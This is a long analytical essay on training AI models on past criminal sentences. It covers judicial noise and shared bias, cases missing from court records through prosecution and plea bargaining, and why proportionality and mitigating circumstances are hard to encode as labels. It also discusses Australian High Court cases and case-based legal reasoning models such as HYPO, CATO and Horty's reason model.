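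Noise is hard to measure in real courts. It is very difficult to prove that two cases are similar enough to deserve comparable sentences, according to a University of Cambridge account of doctoral research on the subject. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by giving many judges the same hypothetical case. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, did this in a national survey of American federal judges. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise'*, recount that 208 judges sentenced the same 16 defendants. Each defendant's description gave a few facts about the crime, such as whether it was a robbery or a fraud, and about the offender, such as age and whether it was a first offence.

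On average, two randomly chosen judges differed by more than three and a half years in sentencing the same defendant. Kahneman told the bank UBS in an interview that the average sentence was seven years. If the sentences in each case followed a bell curve, the average gap between judges would imply a standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) of about three years.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein think one might have expected close agreement, because the descriptions contained only relevant information. But a judge who gets a few lines about a robbery has to imagine the rest, and judges may imagine different robberies. Fuller files do not seem to remove the disagreement, though. The U.S. Sentencing Commission describes a 1974 study in which judges received whole presentence reports, based largely on 20 real cases. Differences of several years were common, and in one case the harshest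 and most lenient sentences were more than 17 years apart.

Suppose that 100 judges sentence like cases, that their sentences scatter around the right one with a standard deviation of 3 months, and that their errors are independent. The standard deviation of their average is 3 / √100 = 0.3 months, so a model trained on their sentences would vary far less than any one judge. But if all the judges also add 2 months for members of some group, the average for that group will still be 2 months too high, even with 10,000 judges.

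In practice, judges' errors are often partly shared. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a mathematical treatment of decisions by panels, finds that the shared part of the errors remains in the result while the rest averages away. Even noise acts like bias if it affects every judge in the same way at once. If a quarter of the variance in the 100 judges' errors came from something they shared, the standard deviation of their average would be about 1.5 months instead of 0.3. Judges who went to the same law schools and read the same newspapers may well share that much.

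A racial gap in American sentences may be an example of a leaning that judges share. *Why Judges Matter at Sentencing* reports a Sentencing Commission finding from well over a decade ago that Black men received sentences 23.3% longer than white men's, with other measured factors held constant. Unmeasured differences between the cases could account for some of this gap. Whatever its cause, a model trained on these sentences would reproduce it if its inputs let it distinguish the groups.

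Deleting the field for race would not necessarily remove this bias. Freiberger notes that details such as a person's neighbourhood or finances can correlate strongly with ethnicity, so a model can pick up the same bias through them. If the inputs revealed nothing about a defendant's group, the gap between groups would disappear, but the model would spread the extra punishment across all defendants. For example, if a quarter of defendants had wrongly received 2 extra months, the model would add half a month to everyone's sentence.

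A model can also learn the habits of individual judges. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) trained models on French appeal rulings about where a child should live after its parents separate, a decision in which the law gives judges wide discretion. Models trained on a single judge's rulings predicted that judge's later decisions better than a model trained on many judges' rulings, although the pooled model had 20 to 100 times as many examples. The best single-judge models scored 92.85% on a common accuracy measure, and the pooled model scored 82.63%. Comparing the best single-judge result with the only pooled result exaggerates the difference, but the single-judge models also did badly on other judges' cases. The disagreements therefore came partly from the judges' stable habits and not just from day-to-day variation.

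A pooled model blends those habits. In the 1974 study, some American judges were lenient towards drug traffickers and harsh towards white-collar offenders, and others were the reverse. Averaging the two produces a policy that is moderate towards both groups of offenders, which perhaps none of the judges held. If the inputs include the courthouse, the model can learn that courthouse's habits and reproduce the differences between judges in its predictions.

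### Can a model of judges do better than the judges?

A formula fitted to an expert's judgments can outperform the expert. Lewis Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to each psychologist's judgments, and on average the formulas were slightly more accurate than the psychologists. Robyn Dawes (1971) found much the same with a committee that selected graduate students. The usual explanation is that the formula applies the expert's own policy without the expert's lapses.

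*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a similar result from research on which defendants to release before trial. A model trained only to predict the judges' decisions did better than the judges at reducing crime, which the researchers measured mainly by missed court dates.

A little algebra shows when to expect this. Write a judge's sentence as

*y* = *m*(*x*) + *u* + *e*,

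where *m*(*x*) is the average sentence for the recorded inputs, *u* is a justified adjustment for facts that nobody recorded, and *e* is noise. The right sentence is then *m*(*x*) + *u*, so the judge's error is *e*. The model returns *m*(*x*) alone, so the size of its error is *u*. Measured by squared error, the model beats the judge whenever noise varies more than justified adjustments do.

Suppose the right sentence is 6 months for people like A and 1 month for people like B. The model's 5.5 months is half a month too low for the ninety people like A and 4.5 months too high for the ten like B, so its average squared error is 2.25. If the judges' noise has a standard deviation of 3 months, their average squared error is 9, four times the model's. But for people like B, the model's squared error is 20.25, more than twice the judges'. A developer who looked only at the total would still report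 a large success, because the model cuts the squared error from 9 to 0.25 for each of the ninety people like A, and that gain outweighs the loss to the ten like B.

Goldberg's result is also hard to apply to sentencing. Researchers can check a judgment about a patient against the diagnosis, and a prediction about a defendant against whether he comes to court. No later event shows that A should have got 6 months, so anyone who claims that a sentencing model outperforms judges must first decide which sentences were correct.

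### The case for learning from judges anyway

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein make the case for fixed formulas in *Noise* (2021). A formula gives the same answer to the same inputs every time, so it has no noise. It may still be biased, but people can examine it in ways they cannot examine a judge. An auditor can run thousands of invented cases through a model, change one detail at a time, and see which changes affect the sentence. Zambrano found it impractical to recruit judges for such an experiment and writes that they tend to take offence at the suggestion.

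This argument is strong where the alternative is the unexplained sentencing that Frankel described. A formula could spare a defendant three extra years that a judge would have imposed by chance.

Models that predict judges' decisions can reveal influences that no judge would mention. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a model to predict from mugshots alone which defendants judges in a North Carolina county would detain before trial. The face accounted for up to half of the variation in detention that their models could predict. By altering the images and asking people what had changed, they found that judges were less likely to jail defendants who looked well groomed or had fuller faces. A program trained without photographs cannot use these features directly. It averages over them as it does over B's motive, but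 here the averaging is a good thing.

An audit can also leave people unsure why a phrase affects a model's predictions. Lensen and Betkier (2022), in *Could AI play a role in the justice system?*, trained a model on 302 New Zealand assault cases, with sentences from zero to 14.5 years, and tested it on 50 new ones. Its average error was just under 12 months. They could see which phrases the model weighed most heavily. "Firearm" went with longer sentences, as expected, but so did "young person", while "Facebook" went with shorter ones, and they could not explain these last two. "Young person" may often have referred to the victim. Knowing a phrase's weight is useful, but someone still has to work out what the phrase stands for.

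For B the difficulty is more basic. If the data contain no information about motive, an auditor cannot vary it and will find that the model treats A and B with perfect consistency.

### When a justified departure looks like noise

Lensen and Betkier describe a "desirable inconsistency" that comes from fitting the sentence to the person. In the equation above, *u* is this inconsistency and *e* is noise. The data contain only their sum, and no statistical method can separate the two using only the recorded inputs and the sentences.

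*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how often this may happen. The researchers studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, who had to choose between releasing a defendant on a personal bond, with nothing to pay up front, and setting a cash amount. For each magistrate, they generated many simple decision trees (short sequences of yes-or-no questions) that fitted the decisions about as well as possible. About 18% of the decisions did not fit any of the trees for the magistrate who made them.

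The researchers then read the paperwork for 100 of these misfits. Each was explained by a mistake on the form, a charge in another county that was missing from the data, or a detail that the magistrate knew but the database didn't include. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody somewhere else, and the magistrate released him on a personal bond. Two other defendants faced the same class of family assault charge, but the magistrate set cash bail for only one of them because that attack was much more violent.

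These results are about bail, not sentencing, and rest on the magistrates' own written reasons. A magistrate who acted from prejudice is unlikely to have written that down, so the check cannot show that all 100 decisions were sound. On similar cases, each magistrate repeated their earlier decision about 76% of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, not much more often than coin tosses would, so the same courthouse produced noise as well as justified departures.

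Manchanda and colleagues described the misfits as noise and removed them before fitting their final models. This made sense because they wanted to describe each magistrate's usual habits, and they say they do not want to replace judges. But many developers clean their data in a similar way, and one who did so while building a sentencing model would delete B's case because the judge had listened to B.

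A different kind of evidence can separate the two. If 20 judges independently read B's full file and 18 of them go well below the usual sentence, the departure is very unlikely to be chance. Courts don't normally collect such evidence, because each defendant gets one sentence from one judge or panel. A written reason is the next best evidence, if the court records it truthfully and the developer keeps it in the input.

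### Cases and bargains missing from the record

Even a complete record of sentencing would leave out the cases that other officials kept from reaching a judge. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, point out that programs for predicting judgments learn only from cases that prosecutors chose to bring. Chinese prosecutors can drop a case because the evidence is weak, because the conduct was not a crime, or because the suspect is guilty but does not need punishment. Courts acquit fewer than one in a thousand of the defendants whom prosecutors bring to trial. The training data therefore contain many guilty people who went to prison but hardly any whom the system let off.

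Lu and colleagues collected 4,630 published decisions by prosecutors and had seven language models predict them. They scored the predictions from 0 to 1, counting both missed cases and false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored 0.92 on suspects whom prosecutors charged but only 0.58 on guilty suspects whom they let off. GPT-5.4 scored 0.91 and 0.32. Further training with rewards for correct answers did not teach a model to tell the two groups apart reliably in new cases.

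A prosecutor might well let off someone like B, who has a sick child and has begun repayment. Suppose prosecutors had dropped ten more cases like B's. The average punishment for everyone like B would then be half a month instead of 1 month, and the average for the whole group of 110 would be 5 months instead of 5.5. A model trained on court records would still predict 5.5 months, because those ten people never appeared in court. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that published judgments are also incomplete, because some cases are never made public.

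Charging and plea bargains also distort the cases that do reach the data. In the United States most convictions follow a guilty plea, often after the prosecutor has agreed to reduce or drop a charge. The record of conviction shows the offence the parties agreed on, which may not be the one committed. If A had stolen 20,000 but pleaded guilty to stealing 2,000, the fields for A and B would match even though A had stolen ten times as much. Similarly, a database of convictions and sentences would make James Woodson, the lookout, seem a far worse offender than the man who entered the shop with the gunman and later made a plea bargain.

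Pleas can also make one group's sentences longer without any prejudice by the judge. Freiberger reports that defendants from ethnic minorities in England and Wales are less likely than white defendants to plead guilty, and a guilty plea can cut a sentence significantly. In a 2017 review commissioned by the government, the politician David Lammy attributed the difference to a lack of trust in police and solicitors. A model given the plea as an input will learn to give longer sentences to people who did not plead guilty, and an auditor may see nothing wrong with that. Without the plea, the model can instead learn to give longer sentences to people from postcodes where fewer defendants plead guilty.

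## Why are proportionality and personal circumstances hard to encode as labelled examples?

Dropped charges and plea bargains distort the record before a developer sees it. Even if a court had recorded everything about B, including the child's illness, the cost of the treatment, the repayments and the years of good service, the developer would still have to turn all this into inputs and pair them with a single sentence, which creates further problems. Larger data sets help with only some of the difficulties.

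### Most combinations of circumstances have no precedent

A form with 20 yes-or-no circumstances, such as remorse, ill health or a dependent child, can describe 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different profiles. If a country's courts have recorded 10,000 thefts from employers, those cases cover less than 1% of the profiles.

The gap is less serious than it sounds, because some profiles are far more common than others. If each circumstance occurs in one case in ten, independently of the rest, about 12% of defendants have none of them and another 27% have exactly one, so these defendants have plenty of precedents. But any particular combination of four circumstances, with the other 16 absent, occurs in only about one in 54,000 cases. Around 13% of defendants have four or more circumstances, and most of them would match nobody among the 10,000.

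Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, defends automated sentencing in principle and answers the objection that every case is unique. A case has endlessly many properties, including the victim's favourite breakfast cereal and the temperature in Marrakesh at the time, but only a few bear on the sentence. A theory of just sentencing identifies them, whether a judge or a program applies it. This reply works for irrelevant properties, but it doesn't reduce the million profiles, which come from just 20 circumstances that could all be relevant.

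A model can predict a sentence for a combination of circumstances that no court has seen. The simplest kind starts from a base sentence and adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each circumstance, so it has to learn 21 numbers instead of a million. The amounts for rare circumstances are unreliable, though, because they depend on a handful of judges who may have been unusually harsh or lenient. Developers therefore often penalize large adjustments in training, which keeps predictions near the usual sentence unless there is strong evidence in the data for a different one.

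Take a model that does have a field for B's motive, and let the usual sentence be 6 months. Suppose that *n* past thieves had this motive and received *ȳ* months on average. If the model minimises the squared error plus *k* times the square of its adjustment, it predicts

6 + *n*(*ȳ* − 6) / (*n* + *k*).

With *ȳ* = 1 and *k* = 10, the prediction for B is about 5.5 months after one such case, 3.5 after ten and 1.5 after a hundred. Even with the motive recorded, the model still predicts most of the usual sentence for B until the courts have sentenced enough people like B. This caution makes sense on average, because one lenient sentence may be a fluke, but if the judges were right to be lenient, B's predicted sentence is too long.

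Adding more cases solves this problem, but slowly. If one employee theft in 1,000 has B's motive, a developer needs about 100,000 employee theft cases to collect 100 examples.

Text descriptions can help with fewer past cases than yes-or-no fields need. A field for a child's treatment has nothing in common with a field for a parent's funeral, but a language model trained on a wide range of text before it sees any judgments can place the two descriptions close together, along with thefts to pay for a partner's operation or to stop an eviction. B's prediction then draws on all of those cases. This works only if the judgments contain the description and if similar wording goes with similar blame. "She needed the money for her son's treatment" and "She falsely claimed that she needed the money for her son's treatment" are very similar in wording but imply different levels of blame.

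### The same fact can count in opposite directions

Adjusting a sentence by a fixed amount for each circumstance only makes sense if the circumstance always matters in the same way. Good standing normally lowers a sentence. But if an employer let a bookkeeper handle the accounts alone because of that good standing, a court may think it makes the bookkeeper's theft worse. In *Wong v The Queen* (2001), three judges of the High Court of Australia made the general point that something that mitigates one offence may aggravate another.

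The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that reasons of every kind behave like this, a view he calls the holism of reasons. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, defines it as the doctrine that a fact which gives a reason in one case may give none in another, or may even count the opposite way. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But for someone who believes that a drug has swapped red and blue in their vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue, and no longer even an outweighed reason to believe that it is red.

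The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that holists separate a reason from the facts that affect it. A "defeater" cancels the reason, an "enabler" allows it to count, and other facts strengthen or weaken it. For example, B's repayments might be a reason for leniency, but not if B made them with money stolen from someone else.

A model can represent a change of direction with a term for the combination. Let *G* be 1 for a defendant of good standing and 0 for anyone else, let *T* be 1 for a breach of trust, and let *t* be the months that a breach normally adds. In the formula

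sentence = base + *tT* − 2*G* + 3*GT*,

good standing takes 2 months off an ordinary theft and adds 1 month to a theft in breach of trust. Without the last term, the model has to settle on one figure for good standing. If a fifth of the cases involve a breach of trust, and good standing is equally common in both groups, that figure is a reduction of 1.4 months, which is wrong for everyone.

Decision trees and neural networks can find such combinations without a programmer listing them. Thomsen counts this as an advantage over human judges, who tend to use mental shortcuts when they weigh many factors by intuition. But twenty circumstances form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and the model needs enough cases of each to distinguish a real change of direction from chance.

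Dancy draws a broader conclusion from holism, that moral judgment does not depend on having a suitable set of principles. His opponents, the generalists, reply that the changes of direction may follow a pattern that someone could write down, like the formula for good standing. A trained model can learn these changes only if they recur often enough to show up in the data, but nobody has to be able to state them as a principle.

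Dancy has suggested that neural networks might help to explain how people could classify moral situations without principles. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses simple networks that classify moral cases to raise doubts about this suggestion. Dancy also compares moral competence to knowing the word "and". People who know the word can understand both "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", although in his view no core meaning covers every use. The comparison is rather encouraging for trained models, since language models use "and" well, but they learned it from an enormous number of sentences, and there may be only ten cases like B's to learn from.

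Philosophers typically accept that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral fact. If A and B deserve different sentences, a full enough description of their cases will include that difference, and a flexible model trained on enough cases might learn how much it should affect the sentence. But this assumes that the label is a good measure of what the defendant deserved, and where it isn't, more labels of the same kind will not help.

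### One number for several purposes

A prison term usually serves several purposes. Part of it may reflect blame, part may be meant to deter others and part to protect the public. The judge may then reduce the total because of a guilty plea, but the data set contains only the final number.

How the sentence is divided between blame and its other parts matters for B, because need lowers blame and may not affect the rest. Suppose the usual sentence is 6 months and B deserves half the usual blame. B should get 3 months if all 6 are for blame, but 4 months if 4 are for blame and 2 are for deterrence. Past sentences fit both accounts equally well, and so would any number of further sentences, because moving a month from blame to deterrence leaves every total unchanged. A single fact can even push two of the parts in opposite directions. Youth, for example, can lower blame but raise the expected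 risk of reoffending.

A model can separate some of the factors that are combined in a sentence. If the data record how each defendant pleaded, it can compare similar defendants who did and did not plead guilty, and estimate the usual discount for a guilty plea. But data record the purposes of a sentence much less often than they record pleas. To separate those purposes, a developer would need judges to write down how much of the term served each one, and many judges think this cannot be done.

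### Why Australia's High Court rejected sentencing arithmetic

The central issue in *Wong*, the heroin case, was the gap between a sentence and the reasons for it. Tak Fat Wong and Jackie Leung had helped import more than nine kilograms of pure heroin. A state appeal court raised their sentences from 12 years to 14. Its judgment included a table of expected sentences for couriers and other low-ranking participants, based on the weight of the drug. The range for 3.5 to 10 kilograms was 10 to 15 years. The High Court set aside the appeal court's decision.

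Three of the six judges gave joint reasons about a printed table that apply almost directly to sentencing models. They said a sentence "reveals very little" about why the court chose it, so statistics are of little use to a judge who doesn't also know the reasons behind the sentences. The average of twenty or thirty sentences means little if nobody can explain the highest and the lowest. The judges also thought weight was a poor choice of chief factor, since many people who take part in drug importing don't know how much they are handling. What offenders knew and expected to earn may be a better guide to their guilt.

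The three judges also objected to adding or subtracting a set amount for each factor. A guilty plea, remorse, help to the police and the danger that help brings are often parts of one story, so assigning a separate value to one distorts the others. The federal statute listed many factors for judges to consider without assigning weights. A judge must therefore weigh everything together to reach a single sentence, a process Australian courts call an "instinctive synthesis". The three judges thought any numerical scheme would either leave out relevant considerations or become too complicated to apply.

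Complexity is a weaker objection to a computer than to a printed table, because the connections between plea, remorse and cooperation are interactions that a flexible model can learn from enough cases. The argument about missing reasons is harder to answer, because no amount of computing can recover reasons missing from the data.

*Markarian v The Queen* (2005), a High Court of Australia case, shows how sentencing arithmetic can go wrong. Anthony Markarian, a heroin addict, drove a dealer around in return for heroin. The trial judge sentenced him to two and a half years, and the state appeal court increased this to eight. The appeal court started from 15 years, took off about a third, largely because he was not the principal, and then took off a quarter for his guilty plea, which left seven and a half years. It then proposed to add between 18 months and two years for other offences he had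 admitted, which would have made the sentence at least nine years rather than the eight it imposed.

Justice McHugh found no clear explanation for the difference. He thought the method's precision was an illusion in any case, because the starting point and every deduction were value judgments too. On the view he preferred, sentencing cannot be "an exercise in multiple regression", the statistical technique that fits a weight to each factor.

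The High Court set aside Markarian's eight-year sentence. Four judges held in joint reasons that courts may not "add and subtract item by item" to reach a prison term. They allowed some arithmetic in simple cases. They also warned that instinctive synthesis must not become a mystery that only judges understand, because the law "strongly favours transparency".

Justice Kirby agreed that Markarian should win but objected to describing sentencing as instinctive. He wrote that only judges have these instincts, so the phrase encourages them to use public power without explaining it. An appeal court can find the mistake if a judge sets out the steps, but nobody can tell a bare synthesis from an arbitrary figure. Kirby observed that Markarian's appeal would probably never have reached the High Court if the lower court had not set out its steps. McHugh replied that there were errors to find only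 because working in steps produces them.

Kirby's argument is the stronger one on checking, since hiding the working does not reduce a judge's mistakes. But a list of steps can be easy to check and still give the wrong weight to each factor. Kirby also pointed to South Australia, where the appeal court encourages judges to state how much they reduce a sentence for a guilty plea. Such itemised judgments would give a developer better labels than total sentences alone.

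A model trained on total sentences satisfies neither camp. McHugh would presumably object that it assigns numerical weights to facts about people's lives, and Kirby that it gives a number without reasons. An auditor can alter the model's inputs and see how the sentence changes, which would partly address Kirby's complaint but would not show whether the change was justified.

Australian courts still compare cases. According to *The Jurisprudence of the High Court of Australia on Sentencing* (2023), a renewed emphasis on consistency led judges to examine sentences in apparently similar cases more carefully. Official guidelines also continued after *Wong*. In *Regina v Dale Shane Whyte* (2002), five judges of the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal held that *Wong* did not require them to overrule two of the court's earlier guideline judgments, and noted that a statute had since given the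 court a new power.

### Describing a case and judging it

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that judgments become harsher when people mark which facts are present in each case and a program applies the rule to those facts. A developer might choose this method to avoid using past sentences if they don't show the reasons behind them.

The researchers invented four simple rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each rule listed three forbidden features. For instance, a dog broke the building's code if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each rule, the researchers gathered 2,000 pictures or short texts. They recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

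One group marked which of three features were present in each item, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation whenever a person marked at least one feature. A separate group read the rule, decided whether each item broke it, and then marked the features that justified the decision. Twenty people in each group labelled every item. The two procedures should give the same result, because the rule depends only on the features.

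Under all four rules, the labels from people who only described the items implied more violations than the labels from people who judged violations directly. On average the gap was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups differed by more than chance would readily explain for 38% of all meals, and for 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about. For 11 of the 12 features, the people who judged violations were also less likely to say that the feature was present.

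Balagopalan and colleagues tested several possible explanations for the gap. To check whether the describers lacked context, they told a third group the purpose of the descriptions, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, but a clear gap remained. The order in which people gave their verdict and marked the features made no significant difference, nor did asking about breaking the rule rather than complying with it. The researchers tentatively suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer is a verdict, which may hurt someone if it is wrong.

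They then trained image and text models on each kind of label and tested them against the verdicts of people who had judged violations directly. The models trained on descriptions were less accurate and more often reported violations where people had found none. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. Collecting more descriptions would not close the gap, because the model would only get better at predicting how people describe things.

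The experiment differed from real sentencing because its rules were trivial and its participants were not judges. The researchers also chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, and deliberately left out features that depend on a person's intentions, which matter a great deal in sentencing. Past sentences are already verdicts, so a model trained directly on them avoids this mistake.

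The mistake can recur when a student or another program marks features in old judgments and a formula converts the marks into a sentence in months. An annotator may well say that a cashier held a position of trust, while a judge who knew that this answer meant prison might say the trust was too slight to count. The experiment did not cover mitigating facts, so it is unclear whether annotators would also find remorse more readily than judges, which would shorten the sentence.

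### Moral judgments hidden in the inputs

Thomsen agrees that past sentences are poor training material, because there is little reason to think they were just, and Thomsen sees good reason to think that courts punish too much. *Iudicium ex Machinae* instead proposes writing the program by hand, based on a theory of just sentencing. It may be impossible to list every mitigating circumstance, so a human judge would tell the program whether any are present, and the program would work out how they should affect the sentence.

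The dispute in B's case is entirely about that input. Whether a child's illness excuses part of a theft is a moral question, and the judge answers it by ticking the box or leaving it blank. If two judges disagree, they will fill in the box differently, and the program will produce different sentences. A single box also can't show how strong the mitigation is. If a tick takes a quarter off a 6-month sentence, B gets 4.5 months, and so does a thief whose only mitigation is a sincere apology.

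Thomsen accepts much of this and cannot conceive of a plausible system that doesn't substantially involve judges. Thomsen claims that once a judge has entered the factors, a program would combine them better than a person would. That may well be true, but the program would then remove bias and chance only from that step. Prosecutors would also still choose the charge.

Narrower questions would leave less to discretion. A clerk could check from receipts whether the money paid for a relative's medical care, without judging whether that should matter. But somebody has to think of each question in advance, so unforeseen cases remain a problem, and every extra yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible profiles. More past cases would not show what a judge meant by ticking "mitigation present" unless the judge also wrote down the reason.

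### Old sentences reflect old views of blame

A sentence reflects the judge's view of blame at the time, or the view built into the law that bound the judge. When the American federal sentencing guidelines were binding, family responsibilities rarely counted. A model trained on sentences from those years would learn that having a sick child makes almost no difference, although federal judges are now much freer to consider it.

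Balagopalan and colleagues expect judgments about broken rules to vary across groups, cultures, places and periods. Statutes have the same problem. The joint reasons in *Markarian* quote a textbook's warning that a maximum penalty may be a poor guide because Parliament set it very high in the previous century. A judge who knows this history can give the maximum less weight, but a model treats an old sentence like a new one unless the developer arranges otherwise.

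Suppose judges gave people like B 5 months for twenty years, then changed their minds and gave 1 month for the next five. With the same number of cases each year, a model that ignores dates predicts 4.2 months. More data can make this prediction worse if the developer adds even older cases from the archives.

The usual remedies are to drop old cases, give them less weight, or include the date and let the model learn the trend. These work well enough for common cases, but if only two thefts like B's reach court each year, the five recent years contain only ten examples. With a usual sentence of 6 months and the same penalty on large adjustments as before, the model would still predict 3.5 months for B, even though judges were giving 1 month.

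Hand-written rules have an advantage over a trained model when a legislature changes its mind, because it can have the rules rewritten at once. But views of blame can also change through the courts, when one judge gives an unexpected sentence and explains it well enough to persuade other judges. A model trained on past sentences can reflect that change only after enough other judges have sentenced in the same way.

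## Can a program work out which difference between two cases matters?

One well-explained sentencing decision can influence later judges at once because lawyers argue about past cases one at a time rather than averaging them. Suppose a higher court has upheld a prison sentence for A, and the prosecutor cites that decision against B. B's lawyer will reply that the earlier case should not govern this one because A stole to gamble and B stole to pay for a child's treatment. Lawyers call this distinguishing, and it allows a judge who cannot overrule a decision to avoid applying it where a relevant fact differs.

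*Do precedents create rules?*, by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, concludes that precedents are not rules. On this view, a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, and later courts must treat that decision as correct. B's judge can therefore distinguish the two cases, accepting that prison was right for A but finding that the balance is different for B. If A's case had created a rule that people who breach an employer's trust go to prison, a judge who spared B would seem to break it.

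Outward resemblance is a poor guide to which differences matter. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* mentions a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water as relevantly similar to a car. All of them had hidden dangers. A program that compared descriptions of the objects would be unlikely to group them together.

### Arguing from shared and missing factors

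*Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) describes HYPO, an early attempt at a program that could compute such arguments. It covered American trade secret law, under which a company can sue someone for misusing its confidential information. HYPO contained 33 past cases, which its designers described by 13 legally relevant aspects, such as how many outsiders the company had told its secret. Bench-Capon's reasons for not fitting a statistical model to these cases are that there were far too few of them and that lawyers don't reason that way.

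HYPO produced arguments for both sides in three steps. It first cited the most similar past case that one side had won. It then distinguished that case and cited counterexamples that the other side had won. Finally, it answered those points. In a dispute over blind rivets, for example, the plaintiff's best precedent was *Space Aero v Darling*. The defendant could reply that the plaintiff had disclosed its secrets to outsiders, unlike the plaintiff in *Space Aero*, and could cite two equally similar cases that defendants had won.

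Ashley and Vincent Aleven then built CATO to teach law students how to distinguish cases. It had 148 cases and replaced HYPO's aspects with 26 factors. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that is either present or absent and always favours the same side.

Students had to learn that many differences between cases don't help a lawyer distinguish them. If the prosecutor cites A's case, B's lawyer can point to the child's treatment and the repayments, because both favour leniency and neither was present in A's case. If B had also planned the theft for months, that difference would only help the prosecutor.

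CATO also grouped its factors under broader concerns, which students could use to test how strong a distinction was. Suppose repayment and an apology both count as signs of remorse. If A had apologised, the prosecutor could downplay B's repayments by saying that A had shown remorse too. If nothing in A's case made A's motive less blameworthy, the prosecutor could not downplay the child's treatment in the same way, and B's lawyer could emphasise it.

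With 26 factors, each present or absent, there are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible cases. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) points out that this makes it "all too easy" to escape a precedent by finding some difference, and proposes comparing cases one issue at a time. No issue or concern in its scheme depends directly on more than five others, so each allows at most 32 combinations, and fewer than 150 precedents would settle them all. This would be harder in sentencing, at least in Australia, where judges must weigh the plea, remorse and cooperation together.

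### What A's sentence forces in B's case

HYPO and CATO could generate a distinction, but they did not establish when a court is entitled to rely on one. The philosopher John Horty proposed a test, known as the reason model. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, sets it out. A decided case consists of the factors present, *X*, the side that won, and the court's reason, *R*, which is a set of factors favouring the winner. By deciding the case, the court ranks its reason above whatever the losing side had to offer. If *U* is a set of factors for the loser and *V* a set for the winner, then

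*U* < *V* whenever *U* ⊆ *X* and *R* ⊆ *V*.

The first condition limits the ranking to factors that the loser had. The second means that further factors in the winner's favour cannot weaken the court's reason. A later court may decide for either side, provided its decision doesn't reverse an earlier court's ranking.

To apply this to the two thefts, reduce the sentence to a choice between prison and no prison, and assume that the earlier decisions bind B's judge. (An ordinary trial judge's sentence usually binds nobody.) Breach of trust favours prison. A clean record, the child's treatment and repayment all favour no prison, and gambling favours neither. A had a breach of trust and a clean record, and went to prison because of the breach. The court therefore ranked

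clean record < breach of trust.

B has all four factors. A judge may rank the treatment above the breach of trust and spare B prison, since A's court never compared the two. A judge may also rank the breach above all three mitigating factors and imprison B, since that doesn't contradict A's case either. But the judge can't spare B because of the clean record alone, since that would reverse the ranking of the breach above a clean record in A's case. For the same reason, the next first offender whose only mitigating factor is a clean record must go to prison.

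A precedent for someone like B changes the answer. Suppose an earlier court spared another parent, also a first offender but one who had repaid nothing, because the money went on a child's treatment. That court ranked

breach of trust < treatment.

To imprison B for the breach of trust, a judge would have to reverse the earlier ranking and put the breach above the treatment, so B must stay out of prison. The prosecutor can still try to distinguish the parent's case. If B had forged invoices to hide the theft, for example, the judge could rank the breach and the forgery together above the treatment, because no court has compared that combination with the treatment.

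The court's stated reason matters as much as the result. Suppose the earlier parent had started repaying, and the court had relied on both the treatment and the repayment. B would still avoid prison, but a parent who had repaid nothing could be sent there.

A labelled example normally gives the facts and the outcome but not the reason. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, therefore treat training examples as precedents under a simpler model without reasons, in which an earlier decision binds a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side in every recorded respect. B would lose some protection under this model, because if the parent whom the court spared also had twenty years' service and B had two, the precedent would no longer bind, even if the court had said nothing about length of service.

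One advantage of the simpler model for sentencing is that it extends to outcomes on a scale. In *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) use past cases as upper and lower limits on a score. The same method works for months in prison. If A got 6 months and every recorded difference favours B, then B can get at most 6. If someone with B's factors and further mitigation got 1 month, B must get at least 1. Past cases then allow anything from 1 to 6 months for B, and a judge has to choose within that range.

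All these models assume that a factor always counts in the same direction, which holists about reasons deny. Van Woerkom and colleagues acknowledge that their model may wrongly treat a precedent as binding where this assumption fails.

### When past decisions contradict each other

Real courts produce conflicting rankings. Suppose a second court imprisons a parent whose case is identical to that of the parent the first court spared, and gives the breach of trust as its reason. The two courts have now ranked the breach and the treatment in opposite orders. The original reason model requires later courts to keep the whole set of decisions consistent, so it would allow no decision in any new case.

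Canavotto develops Horty's suggested remedy, that a later court must not add any new contradiction. Canavotto proves that under this rule a court always has at least one permissible decision and never has to decide for both sides at once. Canavotto also gives a shortcut that makes it practical for a computer to check a decision. With 26 factors, a direct check would mean comparing 67 million pairs of opposing reasons, but the shortcut needs at most two comparisons for each past case, or 296 for a collection the size of CATO's.

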